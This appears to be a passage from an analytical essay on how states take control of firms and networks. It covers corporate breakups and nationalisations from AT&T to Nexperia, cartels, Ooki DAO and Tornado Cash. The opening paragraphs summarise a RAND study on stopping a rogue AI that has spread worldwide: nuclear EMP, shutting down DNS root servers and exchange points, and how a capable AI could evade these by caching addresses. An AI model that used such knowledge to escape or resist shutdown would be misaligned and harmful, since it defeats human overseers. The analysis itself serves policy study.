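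A system that had already spread around the world would be much harder to stop. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research institute RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice. One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, whose electromagnetic pulse might destroy electronics. A single explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometers to a strong pulse, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth, and data centers may have similar protection. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

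Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet, which has few central points of failure. One method would target the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations operate these servers, nine of them based in the United States. If all the servers stopped, most lookups would probably keep working for about a day before failing, because other computers keep temporary copies of the addresses. But a capable AI could store the addresses itself and use them directly. Cutting physical connections would be harder still, because more than 1,000 exchange points link networks together. Disabling the largest 10 or 20, along with important undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would remain.

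Vermeer expects an unprepared internet shutdown to cause massive economic harm and to disrupt public safety, finance and the control of infrastructure. The United States produces about $30 trillion of goods and services a year, or about $80 billion a day, so a shutdown that stopped a tenth of this would cost about $8 billion a day, not counting deaths or lasting damage. Even if the shutdown worked, it would only keep the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to find and remove the existing copies, and organize the search without the internet.

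## What happened when employees or courts cooperated or refused

The three views differ on whose refusal should matter. If states control firms mainly through the staff, a mass walkout should defeat a takeover even when the courts and police support it. If they control them mainly through the law, a takeover should fail once courts stop recognizing it, even if the staff cooperate. If control depends on force and supplies, a government that holds the site should eventually prevail, even if the staff and courts refuse. In each of the six cases below, a government tried to divide, take over or direct a firm. Somebody important refused in all but the first.

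### AT&T, 1982–84

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) employed about a million people in the early 1980s. It ran most local telephone lines and nearly all long-distance service in the United States, and it made its own equipment. The Justice Department sued it under the Sherman Act in November 1974. The trial began in 1981 before Judge Harold Greene. That September he refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the government's evidence showed violations over a long period. AT&T settled on 8 January 1982.

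Under the settlement, AT&T gave up the local telephone business of its 22 operating companies, which made up about three-quarters of its assets. It kept long distance, its factories and Bell Laboratories. In return, the government released it from a 1956 decree that had kept it out of the computer business. Greene approved the settlement in August 1982 after insisting on changes, and the division took effect on 1 January 1984. Seven new regional companies received the local business. Someone who owned 100 AT&T shares kept them and got ten shares in each of the seven.

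This took far more work than dividing Standard Oil, whose parts were already separate corporations. AT&T's managers had to assign a million people and every building, cable and contract to one firm or another. Engineers at the local companies then had to alter their switches so that customers could reach AT&T's long-distance rivals as easily as AT&T. A few thousand uncooperative engineers could have delayed this for years, but no such resistance occurred.

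In August 1983, less than five months before the breakup, about 675,000 telephone workers went on strike for three weeks over pay and job security. Most callers noticed little, because automatic switches connected the calls that people dialed themselves and managers filled in for the operators, though repairs and installations fell behind. The breakup went ahead on the planned date, but this is weak evidence against the employee view because the strikers weren't trying to stop it. The strike does show that a firm with automated equipment can lose most of its workforce for weeks and still supply its main product.

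The AT&T breakup changed the market more than the 1911 breakup did. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to a little over half in 1994. Greene supervised the arrangement until Congress replaced it in 1996.

The breakup of AT&T supports the legal view, since a lawsuit and a judge were enough to divide a very large firm without marshals. However, AT&T agreed to the terms, partly because it expected to lose in court and partly because it wanted to sell computers. Its shareholders also kept ownership of all the resulting companies. The case shows that a firm will carry out its own breakup when the alternative looks worse, but not what Judge Greene could have done with a firm that chose to fight.

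### The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, 1951–54

Iran's parliament nationalized the oil industry in March 1951. A law of 1 May set out how to transfer the property of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, to a new National Iranian Oil Company. The British government owned just over half of Anglo-Iranian, a British firm whose refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. Iranian officials took possession in the following weeks. Britain considered sending troops but did not.

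To earn much from the refinery, Iran needed technicians to work for the new company, captains to load the oil and customers abroad to buy it. The British technicians turned down contracts with the new company. Captains refused to sign receipts stating that their cargo belonged to Iran, and Anglo-Iranian withdrew its tankers. The other large oil companies declined to buy, and producers in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq raised their output to fill the gap. Iran's production fell by more than 95 percent between 1950 and 1952.

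The order of events at Abadan suggests that the loss of buyers hurt Iran's oil industry more than the loss of technicians. The storage tanks filled up once the tankers had gone, and the refinery wound down over the summer, while the last British staff left only in early October. Iranian engineers later ran part of the refinery to supply the home market. Without customers abroad, Iran would have had nowhere to send its oil even if the technicians had stayed. If the customers had returned, it could at least have sold crude, and probably hired engineers from elsewhere.

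Foreign courts had some influence on whether customers bought Iranian oil. Anglo-Iranian considered the oil its own and threatened to sue anyone who bought it. In July 1952 the International Court of Justice decided that it had no jurisdiction over Britain's complaint. In January 1953 a court in the British colony of Aden awarded Anglo-Iranian the cargo of the *Rose Mary*, a tanker that had loaded in Iran and stopped at Aden in 1952. Courts in Italy and Japan rejected similar claims in 1953, and the Japanese refiner Idemitsu imported Iranian oil. A buyer therefore had a fair chance of keeping the oil, but few wanted to take the risk when they could get the same product from Kuwait without a lawsuit. The Bank of England added to the pressure on Iran by making it harder for the country to convert its pounds into dollars.

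In August 1953, Iranian officers overthrew the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, with help from American and British intelligence. An agreement the next year left the nationalization formally in place, with Iran owning its oil, but a consortium of foreign companies ran the industry and split the profits equally with the government. Anglo-Iranian received 40 percent of the consortium. Refusal had deprived Iran of about three years of exports and the management of its own oil.

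The case is a problem for the view that holding the site is enough to control a firm. Iran had the police, the refinery, the wells and the loyalty of most of the Iranian workforce. A defender of the force view could correctly reply that tankers are a physical input too, and that Iran's police had no power over ships at sea or oil fields in Kuwait. But this means that force works only where the state can reach everything the firm needs. The case best fits a broad version of the employee view, one that counts suppliers and customers among the people whose cooperation matters.

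### Venezuela's state oil company, 2002–03

Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA) already belonged to the state, so the dispute was over who gave the orders. On 2 December 2002, opponents of President Hugo Chávez began a general strike to make him resign or call an early election. Most of PDVSA's managers and technical staff joined within days. Tanker crews dropped anchor, and one tanker, the *Pilín León*, stopped in the shipping channel of Lake Maracaibo with a load of gasoline.

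The government ordered the staff back to work, and on 19 December the country's supreme court ordered them to restore the company's operations. Most ignored both orders. Production fell from about 3 million barrels a day in November to well under 1 million in January, and the country, a large oil exporter, had to import gasoline. The strikers could withhold knowledge as well as labor. A joint venture with an American contractor ran PDVSA's computing. Many of the venture's staff also stopped work, and the government accused them of locking PDVSA out of its own systems.

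In this case the state found other people to do the work. Troops and a replacement crew took over the *Pilín León* before Christmas. The government restarted wells and refineries with employees who had stayed, retired staff, soldiers and contractors. It dismissed about 18,000 people, roughly 40 percent of the workforce. The strike collapsed in early February 2003.

The strike cost PDVSA about $3.4 billion in sales, assuming it lost 2 million barrels a day for 60 days and oil sold for $28 a barrel. Venezuela's economy was more than a quarter smaller in the first quarter of 2003 than a year earlier. The government said in the spring that production was back above 3 million barrels a day, but outside estimates were closer to 2.5 million. Some of the damage probably outlasted the strike, because experienced engineers are hard to replace, but later underinvestment makes it hard to say how much.

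Emerson's account of power as dependence predicts most of what happened. The strikers had power as long as the government needed them in particular. That need shrank each week as the government found people who could do their jobs passably, while the strikers went without pay. Their refusal delayed Chávez's control of PDVSA by about two months and damaged the firm. Afterward he had more control over it than before the strike, because the people most likely to oppose him were gone. The court order made no visible difference.

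A walkout by almost half the staff of a technically demanding company is about as large a refusal as anyone could expect, and it did not dislodge the government. This favors the force view about who commands the firm, but the employee view about what the firm can produce.

### Yukos, 2003–07

Yukos was one of Russia's two largest oil companies, and its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest man in the country. Armed agents arrested him at a Siberian airport on 25 October 2003. The following April, the tax ministry demanded about $3.4 billion for 2000, arguing that Yukos had avoided tax by booking its sales through shell companies in low-tax regions. A Moscow court promptly barred Yukos from selling assets it might have used to pay, and in May the court upheld most of the claim. Demands for later years raised the total to well over $20 billion.

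Court bailiffs then seized the shares of Yuganskneftegaz, the subsidiary that pumped about 60 percent of the company's oil. The state auctioned them on 19 December 2004 for about $9.4 billion.

Yukos looked for a foreign court that would refuse to cooperate with the sale. Five days before the auction it filed for bankruptcy in Houston, and a judge there temporarily barred the expected buyer, the state gas company Gazprom, from taking part. Russian officials could ignore this order, but the Western banks that had agreed to finance Gazprom's bid did business in the United States, and they withdrew. Gazprom's subsidiary made no offer at the auction, and Baikal Finance Group, an almost unknown company, won. Within days the state oil company Rosneft bought Baikal and so acquired the oil fields. The Houston court dismissed the bankruptcy case in February 2005.

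The refusals by the banks and an American judge changed only who bought the company's assets, so neither the banks' money nor the court's approval was necessary under the test for an enabling condition. A Russian court declared Yukos bankrupt in August 2006, and the company ceased to exist in November 2007, about four years after the arrest. The oil workers kept pumping throughout and got a new employer. Several executives avoided prison by leaving the country, but their departure didn't save the company.

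In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had given Yukos too little time to prepare its defense, imposed some penalties unlawfully and collected the debts with disproportionate haste. It was not convinced that Russia had misused the proceedings to destroy the company. The court later awarded the shareholders about €1.9 billion, and an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority owners more than $50 billion. Russia has not paid, and the owners have received nothing because bailiffs in Moscow would not collect the money.

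Yukos shows how thoroughly a state can take a firm apart by legal means alone, without soldiers having to run its oil fields. The case partly supports the view that control of a firm depends on legal recognition, but there is little sign that Russian judges would have ruled against the government on something it cared about so much. If they had, the government might have replaced them or sent the police to the oil fields. If so, the courts made the takeover easier and gave Rosneft a cleaner title, which matters to a company that sells and borrows abroad, but the takeover didn't depend on them.

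### British Steel, 2025–26

The Chinese steelmaker Jingye bought British Steel for £70 million in 2020, after the company collapsed under its previous owner, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. In 2025 Jingye planned to close Britain's last two blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe, which it said were losing £700,000 a day. Restarting a blast furnace that has gone cold is slow and expensive, and may be impossible. An owner can therefore close the plant permanently by not ordering coal and iron ore. The Department for Business and Trade's *British Steel* (2026) says the reason for the emergency law was that owners in financial trouble might cause irreversible closures.

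Ministers recalled Parliament on Saturday, 12 April 2025, and it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the same day. LBC's *British Steel taken into public ownership to 'protect the UK’s national interest'* explains that the Act let ministers tell British Steel how to use and manage its assets, though they did not take a stake in the firm. The Act also let officials enter the site by force and made disobedience a crime.

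The managers and workers who had to comply at Scunthorpe wanted to keep the furnaces running, as the government did. About 2,700 of them stood to lose their jobs if the furnaces closed. British newspapers reported that workers turned away Jingye representatives who tried to enter the site on the morning of the vote. Jingye could withhold its money and its orders to suppliers, but the government replaced both within days. Officials and managers bought coal and ore, and the furnaces kept burning.

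Ministers ran the company in this way for fifteen months while Jingye remained the legal owner. They had put in £484 million by May 2026, Outlook India reports. The UK government's *New legislation gives government power to bring British Steel into public ownership* explains that sale talks had failed and that the government saw no prospect of a price that was good value for taxpayers. The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 became law on 15 July, according to UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 Work packageable things*, and the state became the owner the next day. NDTV's *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye* (2026) reports that union leaders welcomed the change and that an independent assessor would decide what compensation Jingye was due. The business minister, Peter Kyle, said Jingye might be due no compensation.

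Jingye has continued to object. On 25 August it again asked Britain to compensate it for all its losses and appealed to international law (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*). Its objections have not changed who runs the plant. By 1 December 2026 British Steel had expanded by buying the assets of a neighboring rolling mill that had stopped work in 2024 (Tükenmez, 2026, *British Steel acquires Liberty Merchant Bar assets in Scunthorpe*).

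Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* cites the National Audit Office's figure of about £1.3 million a day for the cost of control, nearly twice the loss that Jingye had claimed. Nation.Cymru's *UK Government commission £1m review of Tata Steel’s extra funding request* gives the same daily cost for autumn 2026. That is about £475 million a year, or roughly £175,000 for each of the 2,700 jobs.

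The owner's refusal made no difference because everyone else the plant needed sided with the government. This favors the employee view, but it was an easy test because the government was asking people to keep their jobs. If ministers had wanted to close a profitable plant against its staff's wishes, they would have had the same legal powers but much less help. The Act also mattered because it gave managers a lawful reason to disobey the owner.

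### Nexperia, 2025–26

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). For a year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, activities or personnel, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

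Some of Nexperia's board members had meanwhile gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes over how companies are run. On 7 October it suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* stresses that Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares and has only temporarily lost its majority of the votes, so the transfer was not an expropriation. A similar measure worked on Standard Oil, where the parent kept its shares for a time but could not vote them.

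At Nexperia in the Netherlands, the finance chief took over as interim chief executive. The plants in Europe and Southeast Asia followed the new management, but the Chinese unit did not. That October it told its employees in a posted notice that they worked under its instructions and could reject outside instructions that its Chinese legal representative had not approved. It added that it would pay their salaries and bonuses, according to DealStreetAsia's *Nexperia says Chinese unit operating as usual amid tensions with the Netherlands*.

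The unit's managers then set about ending its dependence on the head office. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) accuses them of refusing to pay for wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, opening their own bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them, and taking the Chinese companies' corporate seals. In China a document stamped with a company's seal generally binds the company, so whoever has the seal can sign contracts for it. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but both sides agree that the Chinese unit stopped taking orders from Nijmegen.

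The Chinese government and the Dutch head office then each cut off part of the supply chain. China banned the unit from exporting certain goods from 4 October, by Nexperia's account in The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*. At the end of the month, the head office told customers it was halting direct wafer supplies to the Chinese plant, which handled about half the company's volume before the crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025). Honda and other carmakers had to stop some production lines. China lifted its ban after the American and Chinese presidents met in late October, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, and the minister suspended his order on 19 November, after seven weeks. He had invoked the Act to keep chips available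 in an emergency, but the most visible result was a shortage. Nobody can know whether supply would have been safer if he had done nothing, since the government believed that Zhang was already moving technology and money abroad.

The court's measures stayed in force, and over the following year the firm split in two. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts because it no longer controlled them, and booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The remaining company had revenue of $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports. Quarterly revenue had averaged about $510 million in 2025, when the accounts included the Chinese units for nine months. By October 2026 Nexperia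 had installed enough capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to finish around 55 billion chips and other components a year, half of what the whole company used to ship.

The Chinese half also found substitutes. Its top executive said in August 2026 that it had begun mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers less than eleven months after the cutoff, according to Zhang's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). The article appeared in the state-run China Daily, which has a strong incentive to portray the company favorably. Wingtech did much worse. Its revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and its shares lost more than 70 percent of their value that year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

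Courts in the two countries have since issued conflicting orders. In May 2026 Wingtech sued in the Chinese city of Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August it announced that the court had frozen about 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, along with its stakes in the five subsidiaries. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw parts of that lawsuit within seven days and forbade it to obstruct Nexperia's business. Wingtech says most violations carry a fine of €5 million each or per day, capped at €100 million per obligation and €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

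Those limits weaken the threat. A company that broke one order continuously would reach its €100 million limit after 20 days and owe nothing more after that. Wingtech paid more than 30 billion yuan for Nexperia, over ten times the maximum total fine, so it might rationally pay the fines if defiance gave it a good chance of getting the company back. If a company refuses to pay, a Dutch court can collect only from property within its reach. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* reports that Wingtech considers the ruling unenforceable in China and has warned that anyone who helps to breach the Chinese court's orders may be liable there. Employees in Dongguan therefore risked very little by disobeying the Amsterdam court and could get into trouble at home for obeying it.

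The split may become official. Wingtech told the Shanghai stock exchange on 4 November that officials appointed by the Dutch court wanted outside investors to take control of Nexperia's business outside China, while Wingtech kept the Chinese companies. The officials deny trying to divide the firm and say that Wingtech and the local managers have in effect already separated the Chinese units. They are asking investors about either a majority or a minority stake. As of early December 2026, Wingtech still legally owned the whole group.

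In the Nexperia case, apparently the best example of employees defeating a state, the employees had the support of another state. If Chinese courts had not recognized their legal representative and protected their bank accounts, the managers in China would have been in the same position as PDVSA's strikers, and a Dutch judge could have had the seals and accounts transferred to someone else. The case therefore mostly supports the legal view. Because the Netherlands has no officials in Dongguan to enforce its courts' orders, the case also supports the force view's point that such orders count only where officials will carry them out.

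### Comparing the cases

States almost always got legal title or control of top management. Iran became the legal owner of its oil, Rosneft got the fields, and ministers ran British Steel before the state owned it. The Dutch court replaced Nexperia's chief executive within a week. When states failed, they failed to keep the firm working as it had before. The workforce's consent therefore does not seem necessary for taking a firm from its owners. Maintaining the firm's output required somebody's cooperation in every case, though the state could sometimes bring in other people to provide it.

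Refusal was most effective when the people refusing had support from outside the state's reach. Anglo-Iranian paid its technicians whether or not they worked at Abadan, and its customers could buy oil in Kuwait. Nexperia's staff in Dongguan were paid locally and had a local court. The strikers in Venezuela had sympathizers abroad but nobody who could pay them for years, and they lost. This pattern would explain why location matters so much in the Nexperia case, but six cases are too few to separate the effect of outside support from other differences, such as how easily the state could find replacements.

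No country's highest courts firmly refused what their own government wanted in these cases. Judges in Washington, Moscow, Caracas and Amsterdam all supported the intervention or left it alone, and the refusals came from Aden, Houston and Dongguan. These cases therefore test the legal view only in part. Courts have sometimes rejected their own government's attempt to break up a firm, and those cases help test the rest.

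These six cases were chosen for contrast, so they cannot show how often refusal blocks control. Several entries in the table are judgment calls, particularly those for the Anglo-Iranian case, where staff, shippers, buyers and courts all refused at about the same time. "Blocked" means that the state did not get what it wanted from the firm, at least in the place named, and "delayed" means that it got it late. "Not tested" means that nobody tested the dependence by refusing.

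| Case | Employees | Courts | Banks | Licenses | Force | View the case favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1982–84 | Carried out the breakup; strike over pay made no difference | Cooperated | Not tested | Not tested | Not needed | Legal, though the firm agreed to the terms |
| Anglo-Iranian, 1951–54 | British staff refused: reduced output; shippers and buyers refused: blocked exports | Divided abroad; the Aden ruling helped to block exports | Britain restricted payments: added to the pressure | Iran canceled the company's concession; not enough alone | Iran held the site; not enough alone | Employee, if it includes suppliers and customers |
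| PDVSA, 2002–03 | Refused: delayed control by about two months and cut output | Ordered a return to work; made no difference | Not tested | Not tested | Used to retake tankers and sites | Force for command, employee for output |
| Yukos, 2003–07 | Kept working | Russian courts cooperated; Houston's refusal made no difference | Western banks refused: changed the buyer, made no difference to the outcome | Not tested | Used to arrest the main owner | Legal, with courts that the government could count on |
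| British Steel, 2025–26 | Cooperated; the owner's refusal made no difference | Not tested | State money replaced the owner's | Not tested | Authorized by law, hardly needed | Employee, in an easy test |
| Nexperia, 2025–26 | Chinese unit refused: blocked control in China | Dutch court cooperated; Dongguan court opposed it: helped to block control in China | Chinese unit used its own accounts: helped to block control in China | China banned exports: interrupted supply for weeks | Dutch officials could not act in China | Legal, within the territory where a state can enforce its orders |

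## Organizations that operate without legal recognition

AT&T, Yukos and British Steel could all own property and sue, so it is hard to tell how much of the state's power over them came from their legal standing. Drug cartels are a better test because they have thousands of members but are not legally recognized. Some software organizations also lack legal recognition, and they need very few people to keep running.

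### Private enforcement in place of courts

The sociologist Diego Gambetta studied how people do business when they cannot go to court. In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) he described the mafia as an industry that sells protection, including protection against being cheated. In one of his examples, a cattle breeder and a butcher each expect the other to cheat. They agree on a sale only because a mafioso guarantees it, and both pay him a percentage.

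Suppose a buyer and a seller would each gain $1,000 from an honest sale and lose $10,000 if the other cheated. If the risk of cheating is 20 percent, each expects to lose $1,200 on average, so there is no sale. If a guarantor reduces the risk to 2 percent and charges each $200, each expects to gain $580.

The guarantor does part of a court's work, but with different incentives. Gambetta pointed out that a guarantor profits from distrust, since people who trusted each other would not need him, so he may encourage some of it. He also protects only his customers. If two guarantors back opposite sides in a dispute, no higher authority can settle it, and they may fight.

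Criminals also have to trust one another. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), Gambetta described how they exchange compromising information, so that each can ruin the other if he breaks his word. This works like security for a loan, but it leaves many members knowing enough to get their colleagues convicted. Italian prosecutors gained such knowledge when Tommaso Buscetta, a senior mafioso, began to testify in 1984, and a court in Palermo convicted more than 300 people in 1987.

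The prosecutors could prosecute members and, under a 1982 law, seize their property, but they could not take over the mafia itself. When a court replaces a company's directors, banks and customers have reason to deal with the new directors because only they can validly sign for the company. A new head of a mafia family appointed by a judge would have had no title to anything, and nobody would have had a reason to obey him.

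### Mexican cartels

Mexico's cartels are a harder test because they are larger and the state has fought them for about twenty years. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023) estimated how many members the cartels have in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, published in *Science*. Nobody has a list of members, so they inferred the number from the cartels' losses. They combined Mexican data on homicides, missing people and imprisonment with a list of 150 cartels active in 2020 and their alliances and rivalries, which a government research council had compiled from newspapers and blogs.

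Their model has one equation for each cartel:

dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θ Σ CᵢCⱼSᵢⱼ − ωCᵢ²

Here Cᵢ is the number of members of cartel i, and C is the total for all cartels. The terms on the right are:

- ρCᵢ, the recruits. A cartel with twice as many members recruits twice as many people.
- ηCᵢ/C, the members whom the state imprisons. The state imprisons a fixed number η each week, about 110, and each cartel loses members in proportion to its size.
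- θ Σ CᵢCⱼSᵢⱼ, the members whom rival cartels kill. Sᵢⱼ is larger if cartels i and j fight in many Mexican states, and smaller if cartel i has many allies.
- ωCᵢ², the members who leave because large cartels are unstable. This loss grows faster than the cartel does.

Prieto-Curiel and colleagues chose the values that best reproduced the observed deaths and imprisonments. They estimated that the cartels grew from 115,000 members in 2012 to about 175,000 in 2022, with a range of 160,000 to 185,000. As a single organization, the cartels would be Mexico's fifth-largest employer. In 2021 the cartels recruited about 19,300 people, or 370 a week, and lost 6,500 to fighting and 5,700 to prison.

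The study's conclusion that the cartels would have collapsed without at least 350 to 370 recruits a week is hard to reconcile with those figures. Rivals and the state together removed about 235 members a week in 2021, so about 235 recruits a week would have replaced them. The study's range is close to the number the cartels recruited each week in a year when they grew.

Most people who are murdered or imprisoned in Mexico are not cartel members, and the estimate of the cartels' size also depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that 10 percent of the dead and missing and 5 percent of the prisoners were. Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, objects that anyone who assumes such a proportion can calculate the cartels' size from it. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues tested other values, but only up to about a fifth higher or lower, so their range does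 not cover true shares that are, for example, twice as large.

They then compared two policies over the five years to 2027:

| Policy | Weekly deaths, compared with 2022 | Cartel members, compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 percent more | 26 percent more |
| Twice as many imprisonments | 8 percent more | 6 percent more |
| Half as much recruitment | 25 percent fewer | 11 percent fewer |

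In the model, doubling imprisonments would leave about 23 percent fewer deaths and 16 percent fewer members in 2027 than no change in policy. The abstract's claim that increasing imprisonment would increase both homicides and membership is true only in comparison with 2022. The model therefore supports cutting recruitment as the better policy, but not the title's claim that it is the only one.

Imprisonment has so little effect in the model partly because the state's capacity is fixed. The state's 110 imprisonments a week removed about 5 percent of cartel members a year in 2012, but only about 3 percent in 2022, because there were more members. A single cartel with no rivals vanishes only if the imprisonment rate (η) exceeds ρ²/4ω. Because the recruitment rate (ρ) is squared, a cartel that recruits 10 percent faster can withstand 21 percent more imprisonments.

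Emerson's theory of power implies the same about a firm that can replace employees as fast as the state threatens them. AS/COA, an organization that covers politics in the Americas, reports that Mexico's government emphasizes arrests and the United States has suggested military strikes, but Prieto-Curiel still wants Mexico to prevent recruitment through social programs and penalties for enlisting people. Prevention would also work through human cooperation, but by influencing people before they join.

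Authorities can arrest a cartel's members and seize its shipments and any money it keeps in a bank. They can't break it up by court order, as American courts did with Standard Oil, because it has no shares to redistribute and no board to replace. If the police arrest its leader, the next one doesn't need the state's approval to take over. Mexico could probably still destroy a particular cartel with enough force, but it would have to keep using it until the members scattered, and other cartels might recruit them.

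### Ooki DAO

The Argentine company bill would offer legal recognition to decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), in which holders of digital tokens vote. Ooki DAO never applied for recognition, but an American court recognized it so that the government could sue it.

The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), in which Judge William Orrick mostly accepted the government's allegations because nobody had appeared to defend the DAO. From 2019, the company bZeroX ran a trading program on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public record of transactions that many independent computers maintain). The program consisted of smart contracts, code that carries out transactions automatically when a user prompts it. Customers used it to bet on the prices of virtual currencies, partly with borrowed money. The company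 had digital keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and move customers' funds.

In August 2021 bZeroX gave control of the program to the DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading in the United States, alleged that the founders expected the change to protect the business from regulators. The program kept working the same way and collecting fees. In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the founders and sued the DAO.

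The law applied to any "person", which it defined to include associations. Orrick held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that people form by agreement, without a charter, for a common purpose. According to Ifrah Law's *CFTC wins suit against DAO with potential broad implications for DAO ecosystem*, the CFTC argued that a token holder joined the association by voting. Outside parties from the crypto industry told the court that such votes did not amount to running a trading platform. Orrick disagreed because the token holders controlled the keys.

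A company would normally have sent a lawyer. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, a lawyer explains that a token holder who sent one risked being held personally liable as a member. On 8 June 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment that imposed a penalty of $643,542 ($214,514 for each of three violations) and ordered the DAO to stop breaking the law and remove its website. The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023) reports that the order also applied to American companies that hosted the site or registered its domain name.

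Ooki DAO therefore received the burdens of legal recognition without its main benefits. The government could sue it, but its members lacked the clear protection from its debts that asset partitioning gives a company's shareholders. An organization can't put itself beyond the courts just by declining to register. In the *Taff Vale* case of 1901, the House of Lords similarly held that a railway company could sue a trade union for losses from a strike, although the union was not a corporation.

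Collecting a penalty or stopping the software is harder than winning a judgment. Orrick wrote that removing the website might be the only way to give the ban any effect. Most customers probably used the program through the site, but anyone with the technical knowledge could send instructions to the smart contracts directly. The token holders could have voted to shut the program down, and the court could have punished those it identified for refusing. The authorities reached the founders and the companies hosting the site. They control ordinary firms in a similar way, but here the people with the keys were hard to find.

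### Tornado Cash

Whoever held the keys to Ooki's program could have stopped it. The developers of Tornado Cash, a program for concealing payments on Ethereum, deliberately gave up that ability.

Ethereum's records are public, so anyone who knows a person's Ethereum address can see that person's payments. Judge Don Willett explains how Tornado Cash prevents this in his opinion in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), better known as *Van Loon v. Treasury*. A user might deposit 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) into a shared pool and receive a secret key. Whoever has the key can later withdraw 100 ether to a different address. The record shows the deposit and the withdrawal, but not that they are connected, as long as enough other people are using the pool.

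The developers uploaded the program in 2019. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's power to change or delete at least twenty of its smart contracts, including the pools. The developers then set up a DAO, but its members could vote only on new projects and optional features.

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Americans could no longer legally deal with it. Six users sued, and on 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favor.

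The law let the president block property in which a foreigner had an interest. Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner must have at least some control over it. Nobody could change the pools or stop anyone else from using them, so nobody owned them. Willett rejected the lower court's comparison of the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, because the owner of a vending machine can unplug it. He did not decide whether Tornado Cash as a whole was an "entity" that could be sanctioned.

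Tornado Cash was beyond the state's control even before the court's decision. Congress could change the definition of property, as Willett noted, but a new definition would not have stopped the pools. The Treasury had the legal power it wanted for more than two years, and the pools worked throughout the sanctions. Even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

The Treasury lifted all its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, although the court ruling covered only the unchangeable contracts. People were still using the pools in late 2026, when a trader withdrew 3,100 ether, worth about $7 million, according to HeadTopics' *Tornado Cash Whale Deploys $7 Million in 20x Leverage on Hyperliquid*. This withdrawal shows that the program works, but not how many people use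 it.

### What the sanctions could reach

The sanctions reduced use of Tornado Cash while they lasted. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that transactions had fallen and stayed lower, although money was flowing back into the pools. Companies had cooperated with the government. The website GitHub temporarily removed the program's code, and the company behind USDC, a digital dollar, froze coins at the listed addresses.

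Losing users also makes the program less useful to those who remain. If 100 people have made equal deposits in a pool, an investigator who knows nothing else has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing which one matches a withdrawal. If 90 of them leave for fear of prosecution, the chance rises to 1 in 10. A state can therefore weaken the program by deterring users, without changing the code. But a determined criminal may accept worse concealment, while someone who only wants to hide a donation from hackers may not take the legal risk.

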